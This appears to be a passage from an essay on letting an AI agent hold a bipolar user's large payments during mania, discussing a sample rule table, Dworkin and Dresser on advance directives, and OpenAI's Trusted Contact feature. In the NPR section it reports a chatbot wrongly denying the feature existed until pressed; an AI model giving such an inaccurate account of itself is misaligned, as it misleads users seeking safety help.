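| Acts covered | Payments to anyone I have not paid before, and emails that give up my job or my flat. Never hold rent, food, medicine, transport or transfers to my own accounts. |
| Limit | Let up to $1,000 a week go through at once. Hold any payment that would take the week's total above that. |
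| Short hold | The order itself is the trigger, whatever my mood. Wait until the next noon that is at least eight hours away, then ask me again. |
| Long hold | Wait seven days from the order, once only, if my sister tells you I am ill and my watch shows under four hours' sleep on each of the last three nights. If there is no watch data, my psychiatrist has to agree with her. |
| Who hears about it | Tell my sister that a hold has begun, but not the amount or the payee. |
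| Who may release it | Nobody can shorten the short hold. My psychiatrist or the clinic's duty clinician can end the long one after speaking to me alone. If I ask for that conversation and nobody calls within 48 hours, the hold ends. |
| Changes | I can make these rules stricter at once. Making them looser takes 30 days, and I have to confirm at the end. |
| Expiry | One year from today, unless I renew it while I am well. |

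Ordinary software should enforce these rules outside the language model, so that Maya can't argue the agent out of them at 3 a.m. Tonight the $20,000 stays in her account and the resignation in her drafts. Her sister sees the message at seven, rings her, and hears how fast Maya is talking. The sister reports that Maya is ill, data from the watch supports this, and the hold runs for a week. This gives Maya's psychiatrist time to see her, and her family time to use a power of attorney if she has signed one.

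The instruction controls the agent but not Maya's bank, so she could still open the bank's app and send the money. Mr F said he had accounts with other banks, and some Gamstop users find unlicensed sites. The protection would be stronger if the bank applied the same limit.

Monzo already has something similar for fraud. Monzo's *How to set up and manage Added Security* describes a feature that lets a customer set a daily allowance for transfers, above which she has to pass one extra check. She can approve the transfer from a place she has registered, scan a code she has stored, or ask one of up to three contacts whether it looks safe. A thief who has stolen her phone may fail all three checks, but Maya is at home, which she may have registered. She can also edit the allowance or turn the feature off in her settings, according to Monzo's *Added Security*.

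On the night when Maya is well and working a late shift, she orders the $20,000 gift for the child's operation on Thursday. The short hold delays the gift by nine hours. But her sister has noticed that Maya answers messages at 4 a.m. and thinks she is ill, and the watch has not counted her daytime sleep. These signs are a false trigger, because her night shifts explain both.

Maya now faces a seven-day hold that would end after the operation. Under the 48-hour rule, she gets the money in time if she gave the order early in the week, because either a clinician hears her explanation and releases it or nobody calls and the hold ends. But the same rule would release the money on the night when she is manic if the clinic were too busy to call. A longer deadline would make that less likely, but it could also hold the money until after the operation. Maya is the right person to choose which risk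 to accept, and she can do it in the spring.

**A real change of mind.** By autumn, Maya is still well. She has joined a church and wants to give it most of her savings. She confirms the gift at noon and the agent sends it. If she wants to drop the rules altogether, they still apply for another 30 days.

The 30-day period is based on Gergel and Owen's report that patients in hospital with mania often regained capacity in about a month. If the rules lapsed a week after Maya cancelled them, she could cancel on the first night of an episode and be free to spend while still ill. A longer episode could still outlast the 30 days. The instruction also gives the agent no way to recognise a change of heart that begins during mania and continues after it ends. The agent would send a gift prompted by that change after a week's delay, as it would any other gift.

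One controversial feature of the short hold is that it binds Maya even when she has capacity. Gergel and colleagues describe a proposal to enforce treatment directives on people who still have capacity as the most disputed model, and most of their respondents seemed to assume that a directive would apply only after a person lost capacity. But making Maya wait until noon to spend her own money, under a rule she chose, is much less serious than forcing medication on someone who can decide for herself.

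### Whose wishes should govern

Maya's instruction from the spring still overrides her order tonight, though only for a week. Philosophers have argued about this kind of authority over one's later self mainly in cases of dementia.

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease, in *Life's Dominion* (1993). A medical student who visited her thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagines that, while well, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness. If she then catches pneumonia, should doctors let her die?

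Dworkin thinks they should respect the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, which concern enjoying life from day to day, from critical interests, which concern what a person thinks makes her life as a whole good. Margo can still enjoy things, but she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole. Dworkin thinks autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own values. Her earlier decision therefore stands, because she did not replace it while she could still make such a decision.

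Rebecca Dresser, an American law professor, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people have no overall plan for their lives that a directive could protect. Those who do sign one may know little about what it is like to have dementia, and people often change their minds about what they could bear. Above all, she argued, the woman with dementia has pleasures and needs now. Dresser thinks others should protect these present interests, even when they conflict with a directive the woman no longer remembers or understands.

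Their dispute is narrower in Maya's case. Dresser defends a person's present interests, which can differ from her present orders. Maya has an interest tonight in having a home next month, so Dresser's argument does not require anyone to send the money. Dworkin's argument also limits the force of the spring instruction, because Maya's new decision replaces it if she has capacity tonight. The answer therefore depends entirely on whether she has capacity.

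Both sides can accept a short, reversible hold because it protects the plans Maya made when well without keeping her from her savings for long. She will also probably recover and be able to say which order she stands by, which Margo could never do. If she still wants to make the gift in June, she can.

The hold is much less useful when the person will not recover. Suppose Maya, at 80, has dementia and sends $50 a week to an animal sanctuary whose letters delight her. At 40 she told her agent never to let her give money to strangers. She will not recover and settle the matter herself, so an agent that keeps holding the payments is siding with her younger self. Dworkin's argument favours continuing to hold them if the rule expressed something central to her life. Dresser would consider the pleasure the letters give her and whether she can afford the payments, and for a sum this small Dresser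 seems to have the better case.

Delaying an order can also have the same effect as refusing it. This happens when a user needs it carried out before an operation on Thursday, or before a violent partner wakes at six, and the hold ends later. Someone who values her manic periods, as one of Gergel's respondents did, may also lose a week she cares about and cannot get back.

Lawmakers have not fully adopted either view. The Swiss Civil Code lets a doctor depart from a directive if there is reasonable doubt that it still reflects the patient's presumed wishes. Dutch clinicians may treat a patient against both her present objections and her earlier directive if her mental illness creates a risk of harm and the legal conditions are met, according to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*.

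Patients and clinicians seem less troubled than philosophers by the conflict between past and present selves. Scholten and colleagues found that both groups rarely worried about it and talked mostly about practical problems. This finding is useful for designing a directive, but people who answer such questions are presumably well at the time, so the research mainly reflects the views of one of the two selves.

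### ChatGPT's Trusted Contact

In May 2026 OpenAI began offering Trusted Contact, which lets an adult ChatGPT user name someone whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of suicide. The feature relies on this person instead of a hold. Like a broker's trusted contact, the person has no power over the account.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets a user name one adult whom ChatGPT may notify about a serious safety concern. The user adds the contact in the settings, and the contact has a week to accept. If automated systems find a conversation that suggests such a concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people then reviews the case and decides whether to send the alert. OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour.

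The contact learns very little, and the sample message in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* contains no quotations or transcripts. It says that the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious concern, and asks the contact to get in touch. OpenAI's guide *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to ask plainly about suicide, since research shows that asking does not increase suicidal thoughts, and tells them that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe.

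This could help Maya on the night she is in crisis if she talks about suicide. If she only asks for a courteous resignation letter, the system may find nothing to review. Her sister would get no alert on the night Maya is manic, because the feature does not cover mania or reckless spending.

Few people may know that the feature exists. In September 2026 an NPR reporter found that she, her editor and several other users had never received a prompt about it. A colleague then opened a new account and saw no mention of it during set-up. When the colleague asked the chatbot aloud, it suggested that she was thinking of another app, and it acknowledged the feature only after the reporter insisted. Only a handful of journalists ran this test, but it included both new and existing users.

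OpenAI told NPR that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no figures, so nobody outside the company can tell how many users have a contact, how often reviewers send alerts or how many alerts are mistaken. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT may suggest setting up a contact when it detects suicidal thoughts in a typed conversation. That is a poor time to set one up, since the contact still has to accept. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency.

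The psychologist Ursula Whiteside ran focus groups with people who had struggled with suicidal thoughts, and they asked for a contact they could choose while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, was more doubtful about people who have never told anyone about such thoughts. They often believe they are a burden, and a chatbot may not persuade them to name someone.

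### When the contact is the danger

A user may choose her contact under pressure, and even if she chooses well, the relationship may later change. One respondent in the Gergel survey feared being bound because "my family are very controlling", and another asked how anyone would know that a new friend was not after the person's money. The think tank Per Capita makes a related criticism in *AI’s Next Safety Test*, arguing that AI safety features do little for people who are in danger from those around them.

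If Maya's contact is a violent partner, he learns from an alert that she has talked about suicide. He could use this to frighten her, or to argue in court that she is unfit to care for a child. Removing him is also risky, because ChatGPT then notifies him that he is no longer her contact, according to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*. A safer design would let her stop the alerts without him being notified and leave him listed. ChatGPT's warning before each review also helps, since it gives her some time to prepare.

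Scholten and colleagues recommend that a trusted person or a neutral one, such as a peer support worker, take part in writing a psychiatric directive. A psychologist told van Melle and colleagues about a patient with an intellectual disability whose partner did not have one. The psychologist thought the partner and the professionals should check each other's influence. An AI company could ask Maya in private whether anyone told her to choose her contact, both when she names him and again each year.

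### When an alert keeps people silent

People may confide in a chatbot because it tells nobody. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at 29. She had told an older version of ChatGPT about thoughts she hid from her parents, her best friend and her therapist. Her mother believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people.

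Her story supports both sides of the argument about alerts. Someone who loved her might have reached her in time if a warning had gone out. But if she had expected a warning, she might have written nothing, leaving nothing to detect. Nobody has published data on how many people Trusted Contact deters from speaking.

Making the feature optional limits this harm, because users who want complete secrecy can leave it off. Keeping the message short also helps. Maya's agent should also keep crisis alerts separate from payment holds, so that she never loses access to her money because she mentioned suicide.

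### When a contact takes control

Real help can also turn into control. Maya gives her sister a password during one episode so that the rent gets paid. A year later, her sister is reading her mail and reporting her as ill whenever Maya wants to buy something expensive.

Under the sample instruction, the sister can help start a hold but cannot end one, see the payee, spend the money or make a hold last more than a week. The clinician who can release the hold speaks to Maya alone, much as the Singapore bank's staff did with Madam Hwang. The agent should log every report the sister makes, show Maya the list, and stop accepting the sister's reports once a clinician has found, say, two of them to be mistaken. If Maya needs someone to run her finances for months, a power of attorney is the better tool, because it places legal duties on the person who holds it.

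Monzo's fraud checks protect the customer from a controlling contact more simply. She needs to pass only one check, so if a contact refuses to approve a payment, she can approve it another way. For the same reason, the checks would not stop Maya during an episode.

The hardest rule to set is how quickly Maya can dismiss her sister. If dismissal takes 30 days, like other changes that loosen the instruction, another user's abusive contact would keep his role for a month after she tried to remove him. If it takes effect at once, Maya will probably dismiss her sister in the first hour of an episode. She could avoid the choice by naming her psychiatrist as a substitute in the spring. Her sister would then lose the role as soon as Maya asked, the psychiatrist would take over, and the short hold would stay in place.
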